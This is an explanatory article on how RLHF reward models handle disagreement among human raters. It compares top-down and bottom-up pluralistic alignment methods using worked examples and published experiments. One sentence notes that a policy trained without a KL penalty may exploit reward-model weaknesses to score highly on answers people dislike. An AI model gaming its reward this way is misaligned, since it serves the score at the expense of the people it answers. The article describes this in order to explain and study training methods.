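# Top-down and bottom-up ways of training AI on diverse human values

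## Rewards learned from human choices, and who decides how people differ

People who judge an AI system's answers often disagree about which is better. Some prefer short answers and others want detail, and they differ more deeply on moral or political questions. Developers use these judgements to train language models, the systems behind chat assistants, so they have to decide how training should handle the disagreement. In a top-down approach, the developer chooses in advance which qualities or groups of people matter and collects data for each. In a bottom-up approach, a statistical procedure infers from people's choices how they differ. Both approaches modify a basic method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

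### From comparisons to a trained model

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. Traditionally an engineer writes the rule that produces the reward. Nobody can write such a rule for "a good answer to this question", so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a rule learned from people's judgements instead. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the idea to two research groups that in 2011 independently proposed inferring a system's goal from statements of the form "this behaviour is better than that one". Researchers tried it on simulated robots and Atari games before text. People picked the best of four texts in the experiments for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), and chose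 between summaries of Reddit posts in those for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020).

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied the method to general instructions. The company hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts, and the team trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine machine-written answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into pairs (nine answers give 36), and each pair is a preference comparison, a record of which of two answers to the same prompt a person chose. Comparisons are attractive because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

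The comparisons serve to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. What connects scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ with rewards $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that a person chooses $y_1$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

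Two answers with equal rewards each have an even chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises an answer's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of two points raises it to 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula gives the highest possible probability to the choices people made. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every answer leaves all the probabilities the same. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero.

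In the last step the developer trains the language model to earn high scores. In this role the model is called the policy, written $\pi$: a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. Training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The left-hand term is the average score of the policy's answers. The right-hand term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and is zero when the two assign the same probability to every answer. The reference is usually the model after it has been trained to imitate human-written answers. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift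 away from the reference model and exploit weaknesses of the reward model, getting high scores for answers that people would not like.

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results to sum to one. With $\beta = 1$, a one-point lead in reward multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by about 2.7. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of training methods, reports experiments with $\beta = 0.05$, and at that value the same lead multiplies the odds by about 485 million. A training run of limited length may fall far short of this theoretical optimum, but under a weak penalty, a modest lead in reward can make the model almost certain to choose the higher-reward answer.

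The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents this sequence as the standard one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. But it keeps the Bradley-Terry formula, which assumes a single scale of better and worse.

### Eighty raters and twenty

The reward $r(x,y)$ depends on the prompt $x$ and the answer $y$, but not on the person judging. As Liu and colleagues put it, the standard model assumes that all raters share the same underlying preference. If two raters choose differently, the model treats the difference as chance variation around one common scale.

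An invented example, used throughout, shows what this assumption hides. A developer asks 100 raters to compare short answers with detailed ones. Eighty always choose the short answer and twenty always choose the detailed one, but the developer does not know this. The short answer wins 80 per cent of the pooled comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model scores it 1.39 points higher (the natural logarithm of 80/20). The model would compute the same gap for 100 people with identical tastes who each choose the short answer four times out of five.

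Agreement between raters does not settle which of the two situations holds. Two people drawn at random from the divided pool agree on about 68 per cent of comparisons, and so do two people drawn from the pool of identical waverers. Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time and call this quite high for so complex a task. It is, but a figure of that size leaves room for a consistent minority. What separates the two cases is a record of who made each choice. If every rater judges ten pairs, the divided pool contains twenty people who never once choose the short answer, whereas the waverers would all scatter around eight short choices out of ten. Bottom-up methods depend on patterns of this kind. (What a single reward costs the twenty is the subject of the next section.)

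A single reward also reflects the developer's own choices. Ouyang and colleagues selected contractors with a screening test for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and skill at spotting harmful text. They prioritised helpfulness during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. They describe the result as alignment to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers. To test how well those preferences carry over to others, they split the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four at a time. These models predicted 69.6 per cent of the choices of the group left out, against 72.4 per cent for people whose choices had gone into training. The small drop suggests that the models work nearly as well for other contractors from the same pool, but it is much weaker evidence about the general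 public.

### Top-down and bottom-up

The terms "top-down" and "bottom-up" come from work at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The preprint of *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) describes existing attempts to learn several rewards as top-down because "the system designer decides the number and axes that one should care about", such as helpfulness against harmlessness. Its own goal is to learn diverse preferences "from the ground up", which is what bottom-up means here. The conference version (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies "top-down" to any method whose designer settles the learning decisions beforehand, for instance by collecting datasets for separate rewards or by training on several objectives at once (an objective is one quality, such as harmlessness, that has its own reward). It also cites the OpenAI work as a top-down example, since a designer who trains a single reward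 has already decided how many rewards there are.

They want an alternative because human preferences are more complex than the axes a designer thinks of. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) similarly criticises current practice for still relying on global axes such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which generalise poorly where preferences diverge. In the 80/20 case, for example, a short answer and a detailed one can both be harmless and honest, so a developer who trains on those two qualities will not notice the split.

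Explicit labels such as country or age group do have the advantage of making it clear whom a developer is comparing with whom, as Wu and Bodhwani (2026) observe in their survey of the field, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. An inferred component lacks this transparency, and may predict choices well without corresponding to any stable value, community or social group. It is therefore harder for a developer to explain to the public why a model has a reward for "component two" than why it has one for harmlessness.

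"Top-down" and "bottom-up" sound like a single choice between two packages. It is more useful to take them apart into four decisions.

A developer can list the ways people may differ, such as in how much they value helpfulness, politeness or length, or let the fitting procedure find whatever pattern best explains their choices. Someone can fix the number of groups or dimensions, or try several numbers and keep the one with the highest held-out accuracy, which is the share of correct predictions the reward model makes on comparisons not used in training. In the 80/20 case, the developer could assign raters to groups using a questionnaire about length, or the procedure could infer each rater's group from their choices. The comparisons can't settle how much each group or dimension should count, including whether the eighty people should get their way entirely because they outnumber the twenty,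 or get only four-fifths of the weight.

The table shows the answers for two typical methods. Rewarded Soups, which Chen and colleagues discuss as a top-down method, trains models on separate rewards and then blends the models' parameters. PAL learns a few typical preferences, called prototypes, from everyone's data and represents each person's preference as a mixture of them.

| Decision | Rewarded Soups (top-down) | PAL (bottom-up) |
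|---|---|---|
| What may vary | The designer names the qualities | The procedure infers it from choices, using features of a model that the designer picked |
| How many | The designer, who collects a dataset for each quality | The designer, who compares different numbers of prototypes by held-out accuracy |
| Who belongs where | The designer, who asks for judgements on each quality separately | The procedure, from each person's own choices |
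| How much each counts | Whoever sets the blend after training | For one person, the procedure; between people, whoever builds the final model |

The designer appears twice even in the right-hand column, along with whoever builds the final model. The table also leaves out everything that happens before the fitting starts, when somebody recruits the raters, writes the prompts and selects the answers to compare. If both answers in every pair have the same length, no procedure will reveal that raters differ over length. More generally, Wu and Bodhwani point out that training cannot recover options that nobody offered the raters. Chen and colleagues argue that giving raters strict judging criteria collects their opinions about the criteria rather than their own preferences. If told to reward concision, the twenty raters who prefer detail would pick the short answer.

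Recruitment can even determine how a model treats people it has no data on. Chen and colleagues suggest that a system could start a newcomer, who has made no choices yet, at the average of all the people it has data on. The procedure infers the two tastes from the raters' choices, but each taste's weight in that average depends on how many people with that taste the developer recruited. With the 100 raters above, the average is close to the taste for short answers. If the developer had recruited fifty people of each kind, it would be halfway between the two tastes.

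A developer can also make some of the four decisions in advance and leave others open. One developer might name the groups, say by country, without specifying what distinguishes them. Another might fix the number of groups at two without defining them, then infer which group each rater belongs to. Because many methods are mixed in this way, asking who made a particular decision is usually more informative than asking whether a method is top-down or bottom-up.

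### What the model should do with the differences

Suppose the developer has found the eighty and the twenty, by whatever route. How the model should answer is a further question. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a roadmap for what researchers call pluralistic alignment, distinguish three kinds of pluralism:

- An **Overton pluralistic** model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that a public finds acceptable.
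- A **steerable** model follows a view or value that someone specifies, and does so faithfully.
- A **distributionally pluralistic** model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would give it.

Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the difference by asking whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton pluralistic model sets out the cases for broad expansion, for expansion with exemptions and for leaving access as it is. If a user asks a steerable model to prioritise people with limited mobility, it reasons consistently from that priority. If 50, 30 and 20 per cent of residents hold the three positions, a distributionally pluralistic model gives the answers in those proportions.

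None of these aims requires a particular way of finding the differences. A steerable model could use rewards for named groups or inferred ones. But the aims can conflict. In the 80/20 case, a model that matches the population gives a short answer to 80 per cent of requests, whoever is asking. If all 100 raters use it equally, they get the length they prefer only 68 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent from a model that is always brief. Matching shares makes more sense for simulating a survey than for serving individual users. Simulated surveys are among the uses that Sorensen and colleagues have in mind. A steerable model could satisfy all 100 raters if each one says what they want or the system infers it correctly.

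Each aim also requires the designer to make new decisions. According to Sorensen and colleagues, someone must decide which answers are reasonable for an Overton pluralistic model, and a careless decision produces false balance. Steering requires a list of the attributes users may steer towards, since a developer will want to exclude some, such as hate speech. Matching a distribution requires a target population, and the right choice is far from obvious for a general assistant with users in many countries.

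## What is lost when one reward is trained for everyone

The raters in the 80/20 example never wavered, but real people do. Suppose that each of the eighty picks the short answer 90 per cent of the time, and each of the twenty picks it 20 per cent of the time. The short answer's share of the pooled comparisons is then

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.76,$$

and the Bradley-Terry model gives it a lead of $\ln(0.76/0.24)$, or about 1.15 points. Fitted to the eighty alone, the model would put the short answer 2.20 points ahead. Fitted to the twenty alone, it would put it 1.39 points behind. The pooled reward understates what the majority wants and has the wrong sign for the minority.

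Fitting averages how often people choose an answer and then turns the result into a reward. This differs from averaging the two groups' rewards, which would give 1.48 points if each group were weighted by its size. A group's influence therefore depends on how consistently its members choose, as well as on how many there are. Even if people who like detail made up 55 per cent of the pool, the short answer would win 51.5 per cent of comparisons, because its supporters choose more consistently.

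Training can then make the model give the higher-reward answer almost every time. If the reference model gives short and detailed answers equally often, the best policy with $\beta = 1$ gives the short answer 76 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 0.05$, the odds in favour of the short answer are about ten billion to one, so the twenty practically never see a detailed answer.

### Ranking answers by how often they win

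With more than two answers, it is less obvious which one a pooled reward will put first. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked this out for data with "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's choices but never reaches the reward model. The identity of the rater is one example, and the instructions the rater followed are another. They proved that a single reward fitted to such data ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda:

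$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b).$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of answers and $p(a,b)$ is the share of choices that favour $a$ over $b$. In other words, the Borda count is an answer's average win rate. (Each answer ties with itself, which adds the same amount to every count.)

At the best fit, the reward model predicts as many wins for each answer as that answer has in the data. A higher reward means more predicted wins, so the answer with more wins must get the higher reward. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally common, and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces the result back to Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry, who assumed that choices really follow the Bradley-Terry formula, an assumption that Siththaranjan and colleagues do not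 need.

A win rate does not measure how much a choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose including the information lowers the benefit to 80 customers by one point each and raises it for the other 20 by ten points each. Average benefit rises by 1.2 points, but answers that leave the information out win 80 per cent of comparisons.

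The Borda count can also overrule a majority, although this looks like plain majority rule. The benefits in the table come from another example in the same paper.

| Share of people | Benefit of answer A | Benefit of answer B | Benefit of answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Average benefit** | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| **Average win rate against the other two** | 60% | 65% | 25% |

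Sixty per cent of people prefer answer A to answer B, and A has more than twice B's average benefit. The reward model still ranks B first, because B beats a third answer, C, in 90 per cent of comparisons. Without C, A would rank first. Whoever selects the answers for comparison can therefore change which one ranks first without changing anybody's preferences.

Raters can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Across everyone's pairwise comparisons, red gets seven wins, blue six and green two, so red comes first although three of the five people like blue best. If those three pretended to prefer green to red, blue would come first with six wins, ahead of green with five and red with four.

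A better algorithm would not recover an answer's average benefit from comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this with two populations. In the first, half the people gain three points from an answer and half lose one, so it helps on average. In the second, half gain one point and half lose three, so it harms on average. Both populations split evenly when choosing. Knowing who chose what would not help here, because in both populations half the people always choose the answer and half always reject it. This problem therefore limits bottom-up methods as much as it limits a pooled reward.

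The pooled reward does rank answers by average benefit if people's departures from the average are random, independent between answers and equally spread for each one. How often a person wavers between two answers can also show how strongly they prefer one. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves a limit on the loss of average benefit when each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and benefits lie between zero and one. If people with the strongest possible preference choose the answer they prefer 90 per cent of the time, the Borda winner delivers at least 53 per cent of the best achievable average benefit. If they choose it 99 per cent of the time, the guarantee falls to about 18 per cent.

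### How far one reward must miss a group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, ask how badly a pooled reward must serve a particular group. They measure the distance between two groups by how far apart their choice rates are, which for the eighty and the twenty is $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$. A group's distinctiveness, $\epsilon$, is its distance from some comparison group, minus the largest distance between that comparison group and anyone else. With only two groups, $\epsilon$ is simply the distance between them. Their Lemma 1 states that

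$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D},$$

where $\phi^*$ stands for the parameters of the pooled reward, $\phi_u^*$ for those of group $u$'s own reward, $\eta(u)$ for the group's share of the data, and $D$ for an upper limit on the size of the features from which the model computes rewards. The mismatch must therefore grow as a group becomes more distinctive or its share gets smaller. For the twenty, $\epsilon(1-\eta)$ is $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$, exactly the distance between their own choice rate of 0.2 and the pooled rate of 0.76. For the eighty it is 0.14.

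Theorem 1 carries this over to the policy. Its "alignment gap" compares the policy trained on the pooled reward with the best policy for group $u$ alone, scoring both by the group's own reward minus the KL penalty. If $G_u$ stands for this gap, the stated bound is

$$G_u \;\ge\; \frac{(1-\eta(u))\,\epsilon\,\lambda_\psi}{64\,D^2\,L_\pi\,\beta^2},$$

where $\lambda_\psi$ reflects how varied the features are and $L_\pi$ depends on the smallest probability the policy gives any answer. The proof contains a slip. It uses the square of the mismatch from Lemma 1 but forgets to square $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$. Correcting this lowers the factor for the twenty from 0.56 to 0.31, though the bound still moves in the same direction.

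The proof also relies on idealisations: unlimited data, rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features, a policy that gives every answer some minimum probability, and a single group that stands furthest apart. It also assumes that one Bradley-Terry reward can reproduce the pooled choice rates, which is always possible with two answers but not with the three in the table. If A beats B 60 per cent of the time and B beats C 90 per cent of the time, a Bradley-Terry reward requires A to beat C 93 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 60.

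Chakraborty and colleagues call Theorem 1 an impossibility result, which is a strong term for what it establishes. The theorem's benchmark for each group is a policy made for that group alone. The eighty and the twenty want different policies, so no single policy can match both benchmarks, however many rewards went into training it. This also applies to their own remedy, which sorts raters into groups by their choices and trains the policy for whichever group it serves worst. The theorem shows that a policy trained on a pooled reward must serve a distinctive group less well than that group's own policy would, but not that the loss is large or that training on several rewards would reduce it.

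The bound is also less informative about very small groups than one might expect, because the factor $1-\eta(u)$ rises only from 0.8 to 0.99 as a minority shrinks from 20 per cent of the pool to 1 per cent. The theorem covers rewards that ignore who is asking, so a developer can avoid the problem it describes by letting both the reward model and the policy use that information.

### What happened in experiments

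Chakraborty and colleagues first tested a single reward with GPT-2, a small language model, on film reviews. They generated comparisons for two artificial groups. The majority, which accounted for 80 per cent of the data, chose whichever text a sentiment classifier rated as more positive, and the minority chose the shorter text. After training on a single reward learned from both groups' comparisons, GPT-2 wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted.

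The two groups' preferences were compatible, however. The majority did not care about length and the minority did not care about sentiment, so a short, positive review would have suited everyone. A reward trained on both groups' choices should favour such a review, because between two equally positive reviews, the majority would split evenly and the minority would all choose the shorter, giving it 60 per cent of the choices. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training can lose a weak signal than that no single policy could serve both groups.

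Their larger experiment used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with opposed tastes. One group preferred answers that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other preferred answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. The team trained one reward model on each of four mixtures of the groups' preferences and measured its accuracy for each group on held-out data. The last column of the table shows the average of the two accuracies, weighted by the groups' shares.

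| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.689 |

Minority accuracy falls below chance once the ratio reaches 2:1, and drops to 0.42 at 10:1. A developer who looked only at weighted accuracy would miss this, because that figure is almost the same at 10:1 as at 1:1. The paper's "total" is the unweighted mean of the two groups' accuracies, which does fall, to 0.568. The exact figures warrant some caution because they come without error ranges, and because a language model following a one-line instruction is probably more uniform than any real group of people.

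Pooling ratings made under different instructions can also produce a compromise that nobody explicitly chose. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which people had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite criterion, so that the type of prompt would no longer reveal which criterion applied. They then tested reward models on 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, where a trick prompt had produced the harmful one. The model trained on harmlessness alone scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7 per cent of pairs, compared with 25.1 per cent for the model trained on the mixture. But the mixed model judged helpfulness with 68.2 per cent accuracy, while the harmlessness model did no better than chance, at 49.5 per cent.

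### Telling disagreement from noise

When a reward model often mispredicts a rater, the rater may want something different or may just choose carelessly. Some methods for "diverse" feedback assume carelessness from the start. Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots on choices from 100 scripted raters. These raters all shared one true reward and differed only in how randomly, short-sightedly or mistakenly they applied it. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, also assume one shared reward, and multiply it by a factor for each rater's reliability. They treat a factor of zero or below as a sign of a non-expert or even adversarial rater. If the eighty's reward were the shared one, a factor of $-0.63$ would reproduce the twenty's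 choices perfectly, and the method would treat their taste for detail as bad judgement. Sorensen and colleagues similarly object that fitting the average preference treats human variation as noise.

Researchers can also see values where there are none. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point to decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed a preference on the spot from the wording. They warn against personalising a reward model for someone whose preferences are not stable enough.

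A developer can look for both problems with data that is easy to collect. It can start by storing an anonymous identifier with every comparison and computing held-out accuracy for each rater. If each person in the 80/20 example judges 20 held-out pairs, the pooled model will predict about 18 judgments correctly for a rater in the majority and about four for a rater in the minority. If everyone had the same taste but judged inconsistently, all the scores would cluster around 15. Accuracy by group also helps, but it only reveals splits along labels the developer collected, such as age or country. Accuracy by rater doesn't need those labels, but it does need enough comparisons from each person.

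The second step is to show raters some of the same pairs again a few days later, with the two answers in the opposite order. The developer can then compare how often raters agree with themselves and how often they agree with one another. In the 80/20 example, raters repeat their own choice 79 per cent of the time, but two raters drawn at random agree only 64 per cent of the time. If their tastes did not differ, both figures would be 64 per cent, so a gap between them is evidence of real disagreement.

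Raters' agreement with their own earlier judgements can be quite low. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters repeated their judgements after three days and chose the same side in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. People who pick the answer they prefer four times out of five would be expected to agree with themselves at that rate. With so few comparisons, though, the true rate of self-agreement could easily be ten points higher or lower.

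Even without identifiers or repeated questions, a developer can get a rough warning that a reward model is missing something. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model to predict a spread of scores for each answer, then calculated the share of the total variation in scores that came from differences between answers. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the mixture of the two. Random error also widens the spread, so a low share doesn't identify what the model is missing.

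Dropping inconsistent raters is risky. When Ghafouri and colleagues did so, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts, so the inconsistent raters had not been erring evenly in both directions. Even raters who disagree consistently may not disagree about values. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and each will answer consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend fixing the question in such cases, which a developer can do only after asking raters how they understood it.

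## Choosing qualities in advance and collecting data for each

If raters understand "helpful" in different ways, a developer can ask them narrower questions. The developer decides which qualities an answer should have, writes a rubric for judging each one, and has raters consider one quality at a time. The developer then trains a separate reward model for each quality. If raters compare answers, the developer fits the Bradley-Terry formula to the comparisons for that quality. If they give scores, the reward model learns to predict the scores directly. This first half of the top-down route produces a list of rewards $r_1, \dots, r_K$, one per quality.

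### Helpfulness and harmlessness

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early dataset of this kind from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers chose two qualities, helpfulness and harmlessness, but did not define either in detail and mostly let the raters use their own intuitions. Raters chatted with a language model that offered two replies at each turn. In the helpfulness task, they asked for advice or practical help and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and picked the more harmful reply. The team collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

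The two tasks used different conversations, so nobody can calculate a correlation between the two qualities from the raters' choices. However, reward models trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance on the other, which is indirect evidence that the two conflict. In the provoked conversations, for example, a model trained mainly on helpfulness tended to score the harmful replies higher. Bai and colleagues then trained a single reward model on both sets of comparisons and found that larger models could do well on both, so a developer who collects data separately for each quality doesn't have to use separate rewards.

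In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) at Peking University had raters judge the same answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Raters first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm from an earlier dataset, and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any category. They then compared the three to six answers to each prompt in pairs, ranking them once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a thorough answer ranks higher for helpfulness, but a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. Raters who had to give a single overall verdict would have to weigh the two qualities against each other, and might do so differently.

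Raters agreed more often when they answered separate questions: 69.0 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on safety, compared with 61.7 per cent when they gave a single overall preference. But the project had selected these 70 raters from about 200 candidates, and each had matched at least 90 per cent of the researchers' own answers in a test, so their agreement is weak evidence of how much the general public would agree. Early consultations also suggested that raters might struggle with "artificially decoupled preference dimensions", so the researchers wrote two guides to explain them.

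The safe and unsafe labels also supply a meaningful zero point, which comparisons lack. Dai and colleagues trained a "cost model", which gives higher scores to more harmful answers, on the rankings and the labels together. The labels push unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it:

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid x,y) = \sigma\big(C(x,y)\big),$$

where $C(x,y)$ is the cost of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Zero now marks the boundary between safe and unsafe, and the developer can use it as a limit during training. On test data from all three rounds of the project, the cost model put 85.8 per cent of answers on the correct side of the boundary and ranked 70.4 per cent of pairs correctly.

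*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) reports that models trained on separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness significantly outperformed those trained on a single preference. But the two sets of models were also trained with different methods, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the preferences.

### Marking errors within an answer

A single rating of a long answer does not show which parts are right and which are wrong. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, therefore asked raters to mark specific errors. The researchers chose three types: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; facts that were wrong or that the reference passages did not support; and missing information. Raters saw a question, the passages and one machine-written answer, and highlighted the faulty parts. The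 team trained three reward models on feedback for about 2,800 answers. One scores relevance clause by clause, another scores factual accuracy sentence by sentence, and the third scores completeness for the whole answer.

Marking the errors took about six minutes per question, roughly as long as comparing four answers in pairs. The narrower judgements also seem to have been easier to learn from. The completeness model predicted which of two answers was more complete 70.9 per cent of the time, while a model of overall preference predicted raters' overall choices only 57.2 per cent of the time. When raters later compared answers from the trained policies, they preferred the policy trained on three rewards in 30.5 per cent of cases and the one trained on overall preference in 24.5 per cent, with ties in the rest. The advantage is small, but it is notable because raters were giving their overall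 preference, which only the second policy had been trained on.

The three qualities are not independent. During training, the relevance reward rose quickly for the first 250 steps and then fell, while the completeness reward did the opposite. The instructions also linked the labels, since raters did not have to check the facts in text they already marked as irrelevant.

### Scoring five attributes

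The chip company NVIDIA tried a longer list of qualities in its HelpSteer datasets. For *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 raters in the United States scored 37,120 answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Guidelines defined each attribute and gave criteria for every score. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) kept the five attributes but used about 1,000 raters, with at least three scoring each answer from 0 to 4. It contains 21,362 answers, two for each prompt.

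The attributes in *HelpSteer2* vary widely in how strongly they correlate with helpfulness, as the table shows. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no linear relationship. The last column shows how much raters agreed in the final data, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|
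| Helpfulness | 1 | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 0.943 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.181 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 0.060 | 0.548 |

Correctness accounts for about 89 per cent of the variation in helpfulness (the square of their correlation, 0.943), so a developer who collects and trains on ratings of both gains little over using just one. *HelpSteer2* presents the low correlation between verbosity and helpfulness as an advantage, because a reward model trained on such data can learn that longer answers are not generally more helpful. But a correlation near zero could also mean that some raters like detail, others like brevity, and their scores cancel out.

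The team's data cleaning makes this harder to check. They kept the three closest ratings of up to five, and dropped about 10 per cent of the samples because raters still differed too much on helpfulness. The contractor also removed raters who consistently disagreed with the others. Together, these steps removed about half the ratings, and agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the initial collection to 0.791. Some of that rise came from clearer instructions rather than from discarding dissent. The team acknowledges that raters may differ because of individual preferences as well as misunderstandings.

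NVIDIA has since collected a dataset without attribute scores. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked raters how much better one answer was than the other overall, and had them explain why in one or two sentences. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions contributed to 40,476 samples. As before, the team kept only the three judgements closest to one another out of up to five. Suppose five raters drawn at random from the 80/20 pool judge each pair, and each always follows their own taste. The preference for detail stays in the data only if at least three of the five belong to the twenty, which happens about 5 per cent of the time.

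Raters' written comments may reveal qualities that no designer listed. *RLBFF* (2025) describes a way to extract specific principles from the written feedback in a companion dataset and convert that feedback into yes-or-no judgements on those principles.

### When the list leaves out a quality

Suppose the developer in the 80/20 example lists only helpfulness and harmlessness, and the rubric tells raters to ignore length. A short answer $s$ and a detailed answer $d$ then get the same score on both qualities. If the developer combines the rewards in a weighted sum with weights $w_k$, the difference between the two answers is

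$$\sum_k w_k\big(r_k(x,s)-r_k(x,d)\big)=0$$

for every possible choice of weights. Since neither answer has a higher reward, the best policy produces them in the same ratio as the reference model. If the reference model gives short answers half the time, so will the trained model, and both groups will get what they want half the time. Collecting more comparisons with the same rubric won't help, because raters have no way to express the preference that divides them.

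If the rubric doesn't mention length, raters' preferences about length can still affect which answer they judge more helpful. Eighty raters then choose the short answer as more helpful and twenty choose the detailed one, so the helpfulness reward is 1.39 points higher for the short answer, just as a single pooled reward was. Any positive weight on helpfulness favours the eighty. A negative weight would favour the twenty, but it would also reward answers that everyone finds unhelpful.

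Changing the weights can help only if one of the listed rewards happens to vary with length, as the relevance reward does in Wu and colleagues' experiments. They kept the weights on factual accuracy and completeness fixed and trained policies with three different weights on relevance.

| Weight on relevance | Average length of answers | Clauses scored as relevant | Sentences scored as factual | Completeness score |
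|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 74.92 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 |
| 0.3 | 98.66 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |
| 0.2 | 109.63 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 |

Doubling the relevance reward's weight from 0.2 to 0.4 made answers about a third shorter. In a separate test, removing the reward made them 76 per cent longer, because the policy copied large amounts of text from the reference passages. A developer with no reward for length could therefore use relevance to control it, but the eighty would get short answers with more factual errors, and the twenty would get detailed answers with more irrelevant material. The scores for errors and irrelevance come from the reward models used to train the policies, so they are not an independent check, although the researchers saw the same pattern in 24 of 30 examples they read.

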